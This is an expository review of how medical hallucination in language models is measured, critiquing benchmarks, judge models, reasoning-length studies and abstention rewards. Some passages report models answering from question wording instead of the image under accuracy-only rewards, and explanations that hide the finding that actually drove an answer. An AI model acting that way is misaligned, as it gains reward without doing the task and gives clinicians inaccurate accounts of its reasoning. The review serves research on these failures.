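*Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which the input can neither verify nor refute. An extrinsic claim may be true. Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on a small difference in wording. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, reprint an example in which a hospital note says that a woman denied having edema (swelling caused by fluid),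 and a model's summary says that she denied leg swelling. The summary is labeled a hallucination because edema can occur anywhere in the body, though many doctors would probably call it a loose paraphrase.

Fabricated citations are easier to check, at least if the only question is whether an article exists. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* describes an early case in which ChatGPT invented article titles and PubMed identification numbers to support its answers. But looking up the number won't show whether a real article supports the claim.

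Rates of hallucination about planted details, usually called "adversarial hallucination", can be high. In tests summarized by the software company Respan (2026), models failed on 65.9% of 5,400 outputs. A prompt designed to reduce the problem cut the rate to 44.2%. In a follow-up with 500 emergency cases, such a prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 65% to 7.67%. These figures are secondhand, and they don't measure whether a model told to be suspicious also doubts genuine findings, which it might.

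### From a response to a claim rate

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, measured false claims in the written reasons that models gave for their answers. For 200 medical exam questions, the procedure was:

1. A judge model, Google's gemma-4-31B-it, splits each rationale into claims that state a single fact. Near-duplicates are dropped.
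2. The judge compares each claim with the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation of the correct answer. It labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
3. For each unverifiable claim, a search program retrieves 20 passages from a library of 346,691 textbook and reference passages, and the judge tries again.
4. A claim that either source refutes counts as a factual contradiction. A claim that neither source can support or refute counts as a fabrication.
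5. The hallucination rate is the share of claims with either label, averaged over the rationales.

Working alone, with its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4-mini had a hallucination rate of 15.3%, made up of 4.2% contradictions and 11.0% fabrications. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a rate of 29.7%. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-5.4-mini but had a higher hallucination rate, 20.3%.

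The fabrication rate depends heavily on the library. In a pilot on 336 claims that the explanations left open, Jang and colleagues' library settled 68%, compared with 42% for the passages supplied with the exam dataset. If the explanations left 30 of every 100 claims open, about 10 would count as fabrications with Jang and colleagues' library and 17 with the exam passages, for the same model output. The researchers therefore describe their rate as an upper bound and trust the contradiction rate more.

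They also tested questions about patients' hospital notes, using the notes as the reference. Their definition of a "contextual inconsistency" includes claims that the notes omit, but their reported rate counts only contradictions. If the notes didn't mention allergies, an invented penicillin allergy would therefore be labelled "not in context" and left out of the rate. This may partly explain why the rates on this task were lower, at 2.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 14.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, even though these rates also include claims that contradict each other.

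The study mainly tested whether several copies of a model hallucinate less when they work together. Hallucination clearly differed in 12 of 36 comparisons. It decreased in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and increased in eight, all with other models. When DeepSeek-V4.1-flash worked as a panel of three specialists and a moderator, contradictions fell from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims but fabrications rose from 14.7% to 17.4%, so counting only contradictions would have made the panel look like an improvement.

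### How far to trust the judge

A judge's false alarms inflate the measured error rate most when real errors are rare. Suppose 5% of claims are false, and a judge flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of the true claims. The measured rate would be 14% (4.5% plus 9.5%), nearly three times the actual rate.

In the multi-agent study, two of the three authors labelled 150 exam claims without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other on only 64% of the claims (kappa 0.41). The judge's average kappa with them was 0.55, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but the two authors often disagreed about whether a claim was supported at all.

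The paper doesn't describe the two annotators as clinicians, so this is a check against human readers rather than medical experts. They also labelled the exam claims without seeing the library passages, so their labels don't test the retrieval step, which determines how many unverifiable claims are counted as fabrications.

### When "hallucinated" means "wrong"

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, looked for signs of hallucination in the internal activity of four open models. They labeled each answer "correct" or "hallucinated" but gave no rule for telling the two apart. On multiple-choice questions, "hallucinated" appears to mean the model chose the wrong option.

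The rates fit this reading. Meditron-7B "hallucinated" on 71.1% of MedMCQA questions and 74.2% of MedQA questions, and PMC-LLaMA-7B on 71.3% and 74.6%, close to the 75% expected from blind guessing. Under this rule, a wrong letter alone would count as a hallucination, even though it makes no claim about the patient or about medicine, and the six-sentence response about nitrofurantoin would count as correct.

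These rates also depend on how easy the answers are to guess. PMC-LLaMA-7B's rate fell to 7.2% on PubMedQA-artificial, a set of automatically generated research questions whose answer is usually "yes".

Differences between datasets can also inflate a hallucination detector's score. Vankadaru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity and reported AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 over all the questions. The classifier for Meditron-7B scored 0.80 overall but only 0.61 within MedMCQA and 0.58 within MedQA. Much of the overall score could come from recognizing which dataset a question belongs to, because Meditron-7B answered 74% of MedQA questions incorrectly but only 5% of PubMedQA-artificial questions.

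The detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only general-purpose model, performed better, with AUROCs of 0.86 within MedMCQA and 0.79 within MedQA. This supports earlier evidence that models carry information about whether their answers are right. It provides little evidence about false statements in explanations, since the labels don't appear to cover them. Changing the activity of the neurons most associated with "hallucination" didn't reliably improve correctness more than changing random neurons did.

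### General and medically specialized models

Kim and colleagues (not the team behind mARC-QA) define medical hallucination as any misleading medical content a model generates. Their categories include incorrect diagnoses as well as invented drugs and trials, so a wrong answer can count as a hallucination by this definition.

In a comparison of eleven models on seven tasks, the median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medically specialized ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6% without special prompting, while MedGemma, Google's open medical model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

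The first version of the paper used the Med-HALT benchmark, which includes "none of the above" questions and asks models to recall details of published articles. Scores on such tests combine several abilities. A model can fail by choosing a listed answer when all of them are wrong or by misremembering an article's title, and neither failure shows how often the model would give a patient false information.

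Physicians also reviewed the models' responses to case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and predict the diagnosis. The physicians marked each hallucination, classified its type and rated its risk from none to catastrophic. Kim and colleagues attribute 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. That breakdown partly reflects the choice of tasks, because asking models to put events in order is bound to produce temporal errors.

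Asking for a chain of thought reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to over 97%. In the first version, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were among those that resisted hallucination well before the added prompting, which improved them moderately. These results count against a general claim that reasoning models hallucinate more, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasons before it answers, so its gain came from the prompt.

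Specialized models might do worse because of their training data. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI (2026)* argues that fine-tuning on a narrow set of clinical texts gives a model strong priors about medical cases, while broader training keeps it better calibrated on unfamiliar ones. If so, a specialized model given an unusual case would be more likely to describe a typical one instead.

The paper's conclusion that ability can't explain the gap in hallucination is too strong. It reports that medical models did slightly better on general performance, 88.7% to 85.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few models that is poor evidence that the two groups are equally able. The paper also gives p < 0.001 for the hallucination gap. If that comes from the same eleven models, as seems likely from the identical medians, a standard rank test couldn't produce a value below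 about 0.004.

A simpler explanation is that medical models often start from older or smaller general ones. The three medical models that Vankadaru and colleagues tested started from LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral, and 45% to 57% of their answers were labelled hallucinated. The rate was 21% for the general model, the newer Llama 3.1. The age of the starting model could account for the whole difference.

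A fairer comparison holds the starting model fixed. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images, and Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from it. Lingshu-7B misread 52.2% of images, compared with 65.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and also made fewer errors in recalling medical knowledge and in reasoning. Specialization can reduce hallucination, at least in this pair. Neither this comparison nor the medians from Kim and colleagues isolates the effect of an accuracy-only reward, because medical models differ from general ones in their training text as well as their rewards.

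### Chest X-rays and the choice of question

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on three questions about each of 856 chest X-rays. A program searched the answers for 12 kinds of abnormality and compared the results with labels extracted from radiologists' reports. An answer counted as hallucinated if it mentioned a finding that wasn't labelled or missed one that was. Hallucination rates ranged from 61.9% for BiomedCLIP to 82.3% for Qwen2-VL, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both at about 71%.

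These figures include omissions, which can be dangerous but aren't false claims, so they overstate hallucination in the narrower sense of making false claims. BiomedCLIP, which matches images to a list of findings instead of writing text, had the lowest rate, and more than half of its errors were omissions.

The question mattered more than the model:

| Model | Describe the image | Is this finding present? | Give a differential diagnosis |
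|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |

The rates for differential diagnosis are close to meaningless, because a differential is supposed to list conditions the patient may turn out not to have. The program recognizes negations such as "ruled out", but "possible pneumonia" would presumably count as a fabrication if the patient didn't have pneumonia. A model that kept several diagnoses open, as a careful doctor would, would almost inevitably have a high rate.

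The yes-or-no rates are misleading for a different reason. The correct answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a model that always said "yes" would have a hallucination rate of about 21%. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which had the lowest rates, almost always said "yes". Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on images with and without the finding, was 52.7% and 50.0%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.1 had a higher hallucination rate but a balanced accuracy of 74.2%.

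Results on normal X-rays are harder to dismiss, because these images have no labelled finding to omit. The program flagged 89.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's outputs for these and 54.0% of GPT-5.1's. A third of the outputs were differentials. Even if the program flagged all of them, at least 84% of Gemini's remaining outputs and 31% of GPT-5.1's must have contained a finding that the radiologist's report didn't support.

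Wang and Li also report that 36.4% to 80.2% of outputs contained a severe error, one that could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding. Those ratings came mostly from Gemini, used as a judge, and are less trustworthy than the program's results. Two co-authors with training in clinical informatics checked both methods against their own labels. The program's results agreed well with those labels, but the judge flagged 34 of the 38 outputs that the co-authors had labeled free of hallucination. The judge's severity ratings were within one point of theirs 97.1% of the time, but on a three-point scale, always choosing the middle rating would achieve 100%.

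### Where in the reasoning the errors arise

ClinHallu separates errors in reading an image, recalling facts and drawing conclusions, which a single hallucination rate would combine. It asks eleven models to answer 7,031 questions about medical images in three steps. For a brain scan, a model might first observe that fluid looks bright, then recall that fluid is bright in T2-weighted MRI and dark in T1-weighted MRI, and finally conclude that the scan is T2-weighted.

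A judge compares each step with a reference version. Yang and colleagues test recall by replacing the model's description of the image with the reference description, and test the conclusion by supplying the reference versions of both earlier steps. An error in the description is therefore not counted again when the model reasons correctly from it.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors in reading the image | Errors in recall | Errors in reasoning |
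|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Lingshu-7B | 52.7% | 52.2% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

Misreading the image was the most common error for every model. Error rates for the later steps are lower partly because the models received correct input for those steps. In ordinary use, a misread image would carry over into the conclusion, so Gemini-3-Flash's 2.3% does not measure how often a doctor would find its conclusions wrong.

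Correct answers often came with a faulty description. Qwen3.5-4B, another of the eleven models, answered 64.3% of questions correctly, but the judge found errors in 52.0% of its descriptions. These figures total 116.3%, so at least 16% of questions had both a correct answer and a flagged description. A reward based only on accuracy would give those answers full credit.

The references are a weak point. One Qwen model wrote them and another judged the answers. The automatic filter kept a reference if it had the right format and supported the correct answer, but that reference could still describe the image inaccurately. A model could be penalized for correctly reporting something that the reference left out. Any bias toward similar wording should favour the other Qwen models, so it is unlikely to explain why Gemini-3-Flash did best.

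### Developers' own figures

Companies also report medical results for their own models. OpenAI designed HealthBench Professional and, according to Respan, launched it in April 2026 with a score of 48.1 for its own GPT-5.4, compared with 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43.7 for physicians working without AI.

HealthBench grades responses against criteria written by physicians, and a response can lose points for leaving something out. GPT-5.4's score of 48.1 therefore doesn't mean that 51.9% of its responses contained false statements.

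### Which rates can be compared

| Study | What counts | Task | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Claims that references refute or can't settle | Rationales for exam answers | gemma-4-31B-it | 15.3% of claims (GPT-5.4-mini), 29.7% (Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Jang and colleagues | Claims that contradict the notes or each other | Questions about hospital notes | gemma-4-31B-it | 2.8% of claims (GPT-5.4-mini), 14.2% (Llama-3.2-3B) |
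| Vankadaru and colleagues | Apparently, a wrong option | MedQA | No labelling rule stated | 29.4% of answers (Llama-3.1-8B), 74.6% (PMC-LLaMA-7B) |
| Kim and colleagues | Misleading medical content | Seven hallucination tasks | Benchmark scoring, with physicians reviewing case reports | Median 23.4% of responses (general), 48.7% (medical) |
| Wang and Li | A fabricated or omitted finding | Three questions per chest X-ray | Keyword program | 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs |
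| Wang and Li | A severe error | Three questions per chest X-ray | Mostly Gemini | 36.4% to 80.2% of outputs |
| Yang and colleagues | An error in one step | Image questions in three steps | Qwen3.5-27B | 25.8%, 4.0% and 2.3% of steps (Gemini-3-Flash) |

The rates for Kim and colleagues are 100% minus their hallucination-free medians.

Rates per claim and rates per response are especially easy to confuse. If 15% of claims are false and errors are independent, a response with ten claims has an 80% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.85^10). GPT-5.4-mini's 15.3% and GPT-5.1's 71% on X-rays could therefore reflect similar reliability, although the tasks differ too much to tell. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues) reports rates from 29.1% to 59.0% in medical conversations and complex case reports, which can't be ranked against the other figures either.

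Some benchmarks test whether a model can recognize hallucinations. *MedHallu (2025)*, for example, gives models 10,000 medical questions paired with hallucinated answers. A high score on such a benchmark means that a model is good at spotting false answers, but it doesn't establish how often the model writes them.

Comparisons within a single row are safer, because the models answered the same questions and usually had the same judge. They can still mislead when the measure rewards a shortcut, such as answering "yes" to nearly every question about X-rays, as some models did. No row is a paired comparison, so the *Clinical-R1* result remains more direct evidence on whether accuracy-only training adds false claims.

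## Whether longer reasoning adds or removes false statements

A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances both to catch mistakes and to make them. Suppose a model working on the case of the pregnant woman with a bladder infection writes early on that she is allergic to penicillin, though the case mentions no allergy. The model could later check that sentence against the case and withdraw it. Or it could build on it, ruling out ampicillin because of the allergy and then warning that ceftriaxone might cause a reaction too. The invented allergy would then have led to two more bad statements, even if the model still chose the right drug, nitrofurantoin.

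### Errors that multiply and errors that cluster

If each claim in a response has a 98% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, a response with 10 claims will be entirely true 82% of the time (0.98^10). With 50 claims, that falls to 36% (0.98^50). The average number of false claims rises from 0.2 to 1.

Real claims aren't independent, because later ones build on earlier ones. Suppose the 50 claims come in five groups of ten, and every claim in a group depends on the same fact. The response will then be entirely true 90% of the time (0.98^5). The average is still one false claim per response, but the false claims are all in the other 10% of responses, which contain about ten each.

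Self-correction also means that steps are not independent, since a mistake can prompt a later step that fixes it. *GRACE* (2026), a general benchmark, checks each step of a model's reasoning against a supplied text. Of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model corrected the problem, and in others it used outside knowledge that happened to match the answer. The unfaithful step stays in the chain either way, so self-correction helps a patient who sees only the final answer more than a doctor who reads all the reasoning.

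Researchers have compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, one model at different thinking lengths, and one model before and after reinforcement learning. Only the comparison of thinking lengths isolates the effect of length. Reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in their training, and reinforcement learning can shorten a model's reasoning. Thapa and colleagues found that their models tended to write fewer tokens after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

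### Reasoning models and terms that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a general benchmark of more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", made by recombining parts of real ones. Nearly half were built from lists of medical terms. Answering a question about one of these terms instead of abstaining counts as a hallucination.

Reasoning models generally did worse than ordinary models. On a smaller mixed set of invented terms, DeepSeek-R1-32B gave a meaning for 67% of them and GPT-OSS-20B, at low reasoning effort, for 55%. Two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave one for 26% and 11% respectively. But Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest rate, at 87%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, gave a meaning for only 35%. Jung and Gonen didn't test the model that DeepSeek-R1-32B was built from,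 so DeepSeek-R1-32B's high rate could come from something other than reasoning training.

Among the answers it finished, GPT-OSS-20B invented less when it reasoned longer. It invented a meaning for 41% of the terms at medium effort, down from 55% at low effort, and a date of origin for 31%, down from 55%. But at medium effort it often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. If most of those unfinished answers would have been inventions, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

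The scoring may also be too strict for some medical terms. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list because the phrase never appeared in a very large collection of text, but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. A model that described a rash caused by levamisole would be wrong to treat the phrase as an established diagnosis, but it wouldn't be inventing the side effect.

### The same model with and without thinking

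*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) used artificial, non-medical settings: small grid-based game worlds, chess positions and records of software work in a computer terminal. A program had access to every fact about each setting, so it could check answers without a human or a judge model. Any false answer about the setting counted as a hallucination.

| Setting | Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
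|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Grid worlds | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |

Thinking helped a lot in chess but made almost no difference in the grid worlds. The chess gains are probably inflated, because models without thinking had only 256 tokens for an answer, which leaves little room to work through a position. In the terminal tasks, the largest amount of thinking cut Sonnet's error rate from 20.8% to 13.8%.

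The overall change in the grid worlds was small because two opposite changes partly offset each other. With thinking, Sonnet made fewer mistakes about what was in front of it (1.1%, down from 2.8%) but more about what would happen next, such as which squares a flood would leave passable (24.0%, up from 19.7%). Opus's errors changed in the same way. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can check an observation by rereading it, but can make up intermediate steps when it makes a prediction. This is a hypothesis, but it matches the two effects of a longer chain. If it carries over to medicine, longer thinking should help a model report a patient's potassium level correctly but help less with predicting how she will respond to treatment.

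Thinking was also less reliable at getting models to abstain. On terminal questions where the right answer was "cannot determine", GPT-5.5 did worse at three of its four thinking levels than with no thinking, but did best at the remaining one. Every level of thinking improved its accuracy on terminal questions overall.

Both benchmarks score only what the model finally answers. A model could write more false sentences while thinking, discard them and still score better.

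### Thinking length on medical exams

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 or 23,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on medical exams with different limits on how many tokens they could use before answering. Accuracy rose with the limit up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell.

The 4,000-token figure may depend more on how these models were trained than on medicine. Most of the worked solutions they learned from were around 1,000 tokens long and few exceeded 3,000, so the models had little training in longer reasoning. Part of the gain from raising low limits probably came from no longer cutting the model off in the middle of an argument.

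Huang and colleagues also extended the models' reasoning by replacing the stop signal with "Wait" whenever a model produced it. This rarely improved accuracy and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one question, a girl's kidneys are fused at the bottom, and the model has to name the artery that stops them from rising to their normal position. It correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery, but when its reasoning was extended, it gave false anatomy and changed its answer.

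In another case, the smallest model trained on 1,000 examples reasoned for longer than the two stronger versions but got the answer wrong because it had not learned which larger artery supplies the anterior ethmoidal artery, a vessel near the nose. The stronger versions had learned this and answered briefly. Huang and colleagues argue that rethinking helps more in mathematics, where a model can find an error in its own logic, than in medicine, where the error often comes from incorrect knowledge. Rereading a chain of thought can't correct such an error if the model relies on the same incorrect knowledge each time.

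Extra thinking may improve accuracy only slightly, even when a model can look things up to check its reasoning. In *RAR²* (2025), a system that searches medical sources as it reasons, more rounds of thinking improved accuracy on MedQA and a second exam benchmark by at most about 2%.

These experiments measured accuracy and did not count false statements. *Clinical-R1* found that a model's accuracy and its number of unsupported claims can rise together, so a gain in accuracy from longer reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning contains fewer false statements.

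### More answers instead of longer ones

Developers can also use extra computation to generate several answers and take a vote. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 text-only radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

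Eight models answered each question once, then up to 20 times with a majority vote. Without reference material, voting raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. This tested repeated answering, not longer chains of thought, though some people call both "inference-time compute".

Voting removes errors that a model makes only occasionally. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and the same wrong option 60% of the time, voting will usually select the wrong one. Most of the high-risk errors in this study were repeated in this way. Across all 34 models tested, high-risk errors were nearly as stable over repeated samples as correct answers (87.8% compared with 94.9% on the paper's scale).

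Different models also shared errors. When three models voted, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option. The 15 worst questions, 7.5% of the total, accounted for at least a third of all high-risk errors.

Better information helped far more. When the prompt included a short explanation written by a clinician, the average rate of high-risk errors across the 34 models fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote these explanations, so a real search tool wouldn't do as well. With standard retrieval from a radiology reference site, the rate was 9.6%.

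### Claims about images before and after reinforcement learning

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, with two versions that the *MedVLThinker* team had trained by reinforcement learning, one on medical questions without images and the other on medical questions with images. Each model answered 400 questions about medical images, once with the right image and once with an image from another question.

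| Measure | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Responses that describe the image | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Describes the image, but gives the same answer after the swap | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| Answers that change after the swap | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |

Zafar and colleagues call the responses in the third row hallucinated visual reasoning, but this measure doesn't test whether the descriptions are false. They checked that by hand, but only for a sample of 50 wrong answers per model. Suppose the question is whether the liver is normal, and both images show normal livers. A model that reads both correctly will give the same answer twice, and its accurate description will count as hallucinated. With 400 questions, the rise from 38% to 40% could also easily be chance, and the rise to 43% might be too.

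The last row is stronger evidence of a problem because, after training on images, the model relied less on the image when answering, even though its accuracy rose slightly. An accuracy-only reward allows this because it gives the same reward for guessing correctly from the question's wording as for reading the scan correctly. The version trained on text doesn't show the same decline in reliance on the image, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

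One example does contain an unsupported claim. Zafar and colleagues asked about a liver but supplied a chest X-ray. The version trained on text reported that the liver was a normal size with no obvious abnormality, even though it had first written that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail. The version trained on images wrote the same caveat and answered that it couldn't tell.

### Recovering from a wrong start

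Thapa and colleagues tested whether models abandon an early error or persist in it. They started each model's reasoning with a phrase such as "Hmm, I think the answer is" and a wrong option, then added text expressing doubt and a plan to think more. They averaged the results over three versions of this opening.

| Model | Normal accuracy | After a misleading opening | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
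| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4% | 29.3% | 34% |
| MedReason-8B | 50.4% | 24.4% | 52% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, supervised only | 51.9% | 32.6% | 37% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, with reinforcement learning | 52.9% | 45.2% | 15% |
| Llama trained on the 23,000 *m1* solutions | 56.1% | 45.3% | 19% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 47.2% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 74.4% | 74.3% | 0% |

After a misleading opening, MedReason lost half its accuracy, and in 86% of the failures the researchers examined, it repeated the opening's wrong answer. MedReason was trained only to imitate written reasoning, so an accuracy-only reward can't have caused this. Llama, the model it was built from, also did much worse after such an opening, so some of the weakness predates the medical training.

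The version of HuatuoGPT-o1 trained with reinforcement learning lost 7.7 points, while the supervised version lost 19.3. Thapa and colleagues suggest that rewarding the final answer teaches a model to recover from bad steps. This makes sense, because a chain of reasoning that sticks with its first mistake receives no reward.

Their own before-and-after comparison supports this less clearly. Reinforcement learning on 7,627 hard questions raised the accuracy of the *m1*-trained Llama both with and without the misleading opening, but the opening still reduced its accuracy by about a fifth. Further supervised training on the same questions harmed the model, leaving its accuracy at 41.5% after a misleading opening.

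Thapa and colleagues got better results from a more direct remedy, which was to add misleading openings to a quarter of the supervised training examples. The relative drop shrank from 19.3% to 4.9%. The models had apparently lacked practice at changing course, which chains of thought that go straight to the right answer don't provide.

The test plants the error, so it can't show how often models start out wrong on their own. In practice, a user might introduce the error. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that a bare assertion of a wrong answer steered medical reasoning more than fabricated evidence did, and that the models disclosed its influence least. If a doctor mentions a hunch, a model may therefore argue for it without disclosing that the hunch influenced its answer.

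### Right answers with bad reasons

A model can also reach the right answer through a false statement. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked open models to give a reason for each option in Spanish medical exam questions. Correct answers frequently depended on rejecting another option for a wrong reason. One model, for instance, denied that pulmonary fibrosis causes finger clubbing, although it is a classic cause. Confidence was no lower for these answers than for correct answers with sound reasons, so a low-confidence warning wouldn't flag them. The model that judged the reasons sometimes misread those about negatively worded options, which inflates the measured rate of wrong reasons.

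Other explanations are true but have little to do with how the model chose its answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, and less often when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

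Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that correct answers often come from shortcuts, with the explanation added afterwards. But removing one clue shouldn't change a sound answer when other clues support it. If an examiner deleted the burning on urination from the nitrofurantoin question, a good doctor might still choose nitrofurantoin, because every drug listed is an antibiotic and the patient is still pregnant.

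Random variation could also explain some of the changes. When the researchers repeated unaltered questions, OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer only 73% of the time. Its answer changed after 28% of the deletions, which is about the rate expected from chance if the settings were the same. In the paper's worked example, one of the "deleted" concepts is DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that the printed question never mentions.

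The test does not support the idea that reasoning models explain their answers worse than other models do. DeepSeek-R1-32B had the highest score of the six. Its answer changed after about a third of the deletions, and random variation is a weaker explanation for these changes than for those of the other models, because it gave its most common answer 92% of the time.

An earlier study, *Walk the Talk?* (2025), has a clearer example of a misleading explanation. In one MedQA case, the patient's mental status on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than any other finding, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always cited the vital signs and the patient's refusal of further treatment, which had much less effect. A doctor could confirm that every sentence of such an explanation was true and still not know which finding had most influenced the answer.

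## Training rewards for honest confidence and abstention

An accuracy-only reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a developer who wants a model to abstain can score the two differently. Developers can also reward a model for stating an accurate confidence, or let the user decide how sure the model must be before it answers. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly on trivia and mathematics and occasionally on medical exams.

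### A separate reward for "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns r, a number the developer chooses. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. This is more than r when

p > (1 + r) / 2.

Choosing r therefore chooses the threshold for answering. At r = −1 the threshold is zero and the reward is accuracy-only again.

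Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used this reward to train two small general models with GRPO on MedMCQA. They added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option, and the prompt told the models to answer only if certain. The percentages show how each model responded to the test questions:

| r | Threshold | Qwen-3-4B: right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Granite-3.3-2B: right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
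|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At r = −0.5, training removed the little abstention that both models started with, despite the instruction to answer only if certain. This happened because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is the threshold at which guessing does as well as abstaining. Penalizing wrong answers isn't enough to make a model abstain if the penalty for "I don't know" is also large.

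GRPO makes "I don't know" more likely only when its reward, r, is higher than the average reward of the other responses in the group. Suppose a model samples eight responses, of which three are right (reward 1), four are wrong (reward −1) and one is "I don't know". The seven answers average −0.14, so training would encourage the abstention at r = 0 or 0.3 and discourage it at r = −0.25 or −0.5.

At r = 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%. It lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. With the values used earlier for a patient on land (+1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one, −0.2 for a referral), the average value per question rose from −0.45 to −0.01. If a wrong answer counts as −1 instead of −4, the average fell from 0.37 to 0.30.

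None of the other settings reduced Qwen's wrong answers. At r = 0, it gave as many wrong answers as before training and about 10 points fewer right ones. At −0.25 and −0.5, it gave more wrong answers than before. In three of the four runs, the untrained model would have earned a higher reward than the trained one. Jha and colleagues write that moderate rewards consistently reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

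The test set had only about 100 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The rise in abstention from 0% to 41% or 100% is much too large to be chance, but the differences between neighbouring settings could be noise.

Granite responded far more strongly to the same rewards. It gets fewer than half the questions right, so at r = 0 answering everything earns slightly less than answering nothing. At r = 0.3 it stopped answering, even though the version trained at r = 0 would have earned slightly more under that reward (0.32 per question, compared with 0.30 for never answering). Once every response is "I don't know", GRPO has no signal to learn from, so the model is stuck there. Developers therefore have to tune r separately for each model.

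The experiment has no accuracy-only run (r = −1) for comparison. Abstention had already disappeared at r = −0.5, so it would probably have disappeared at −1 too.

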